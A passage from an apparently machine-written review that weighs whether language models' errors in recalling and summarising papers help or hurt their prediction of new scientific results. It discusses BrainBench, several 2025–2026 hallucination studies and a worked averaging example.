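This is evidence that recall depends on some weights that matter much less for reading. But the reading questions only required the model to find a fact in a passage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a summary would keep the source's hedges and conditions. Merullo and colleagues also found that accuracy on who runs a company, one of the rarest kinds of fact they tested, fell by 78%, while accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed.

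They didn't test prediction. Running a new version of BrainBench on the model before and after the edit would show whether picking the real result depends on the same fragile components as recalling rare facts.

### Whether errors in recall help prediction

Luo and colleagues go further than separating recall from prediction. They argue that the blending of information that causes models to make errors when citing and summarising papers is "a virtue" in prediction.

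Their argument assumes that findings in a field are noisy but related, so many findings together predict the next result better than any single one. It also assumes that models store most papers as general patterns, and that storing them this way causes both the false details and the good predictions.

To illustrate the first assumption, suppose 25 similar studies have measured how much the fungus increases the weight of tomato roots, and chance typically moves each result 10 percentage points away from the true effect. The average of the 25 is typically off by 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points. Using that average to predict the next study gives a typical error of √(10² + 2²), or 10.2 points, while using one remembered study gives √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. A model that had kept only the average would therefore predict the next study better than one that relied on a single remembered study, even though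 it would misreport most of the individual studies.

But a model that remembered all 25 results exactly could average them too, so the example shows only that a model can still predict after losing detail, not that losing it helps. Sometimes the loss would make predictions worse. A model that had blended the studies at moderate and high salt would predict heavier roots at both levels and be wrong about high salt.

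The smallest GPT-2 matched the experts on BrainBench but is probably far too small to recall many papers accurately, which fits the weaker claim. The argument applies less well to reading, because a model can, without blending any memories, drop "may" from the conclusion of a paper it has been given.

Luo and colleagues suggest varying the training data, for example by adding psychology papers or giving more weight to recent or highly cited papers, and measuring how BrainBench scores change. This would show which literature helps prediction, but not whether recall errors also help it.

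The experiments closest to testing a link between false statements and original ideas measure other things. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods for reducing hallucination on models that were writing code and stories. If false statements and original ideas had a single source, all three methods should have made the output less varied. Adjusting the model's token probabilities did make it slightly less varied, but having the model question and revise its own draft made it more varied, and supplying retrieved documents made little difference.

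*Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity, after reading mostly inaccurate descriptions written by language models. In the headline result, Falcon3-Mamba-7B's score rose from 44.1 without a description to 53.7 with one from GPT-4o. Chance is 50 on this scale, so the model went from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. For the other six models, accurate descriptions from a chemical database worked better than the inaccurate ones. The database descriptions include the compound's name, which may have helped the models recall what they knew about it.

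*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) reports that speculative output was useful for generating hypotheses only after it had been criticised and filtered in other steps. Asking a model directly for hypotheses was among the weakest methods.

The opposing view is that good predictions depend on accurate recall and reading. In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models how pairs of genes, chemicals and diseases are related, using relationships reported in papers from 2024 onwards, after the models' training data ended. For each pair, the model chose one of two opposite kinds of relationship or no relationship. GPT-4o got 61.8% right unaided and 67.0% when given earlier literature and a database of known relationships. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.2% to 39.6% with the same help, so supplying knowledge isn't enough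 if the model can't use it.

Xiong and colleagues also split each explanation into claims and checked how many had support in the earlier sources. Predictions were right 61% of the time overall, but 73% of the time when more than 80% of the claims had support. This counts against the idea that inventing claims helps prediction. It doesn't prove that accuracy causes good predictions, because a well-studied gene is easier both to write about accurately and to make predictions about. In SciPredict, supplying background facts improved predictions, which also suggests that accurate information helps, but the people who chose the facts knew the results.

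The two views conflict less than they seem to. A forecaster needs accurate knowledge of what usually happens and when it doesn't, but often doesn't need to know which paper reported what. Researchers could test whether garbling details helps a model predict new results by training two copies of a model on the same literature and showing one of them each paper many more times, so that it memorises the details. If the strong version of Luo and colleagues' claim is right, that copy should recall papers better and predict new results worse.
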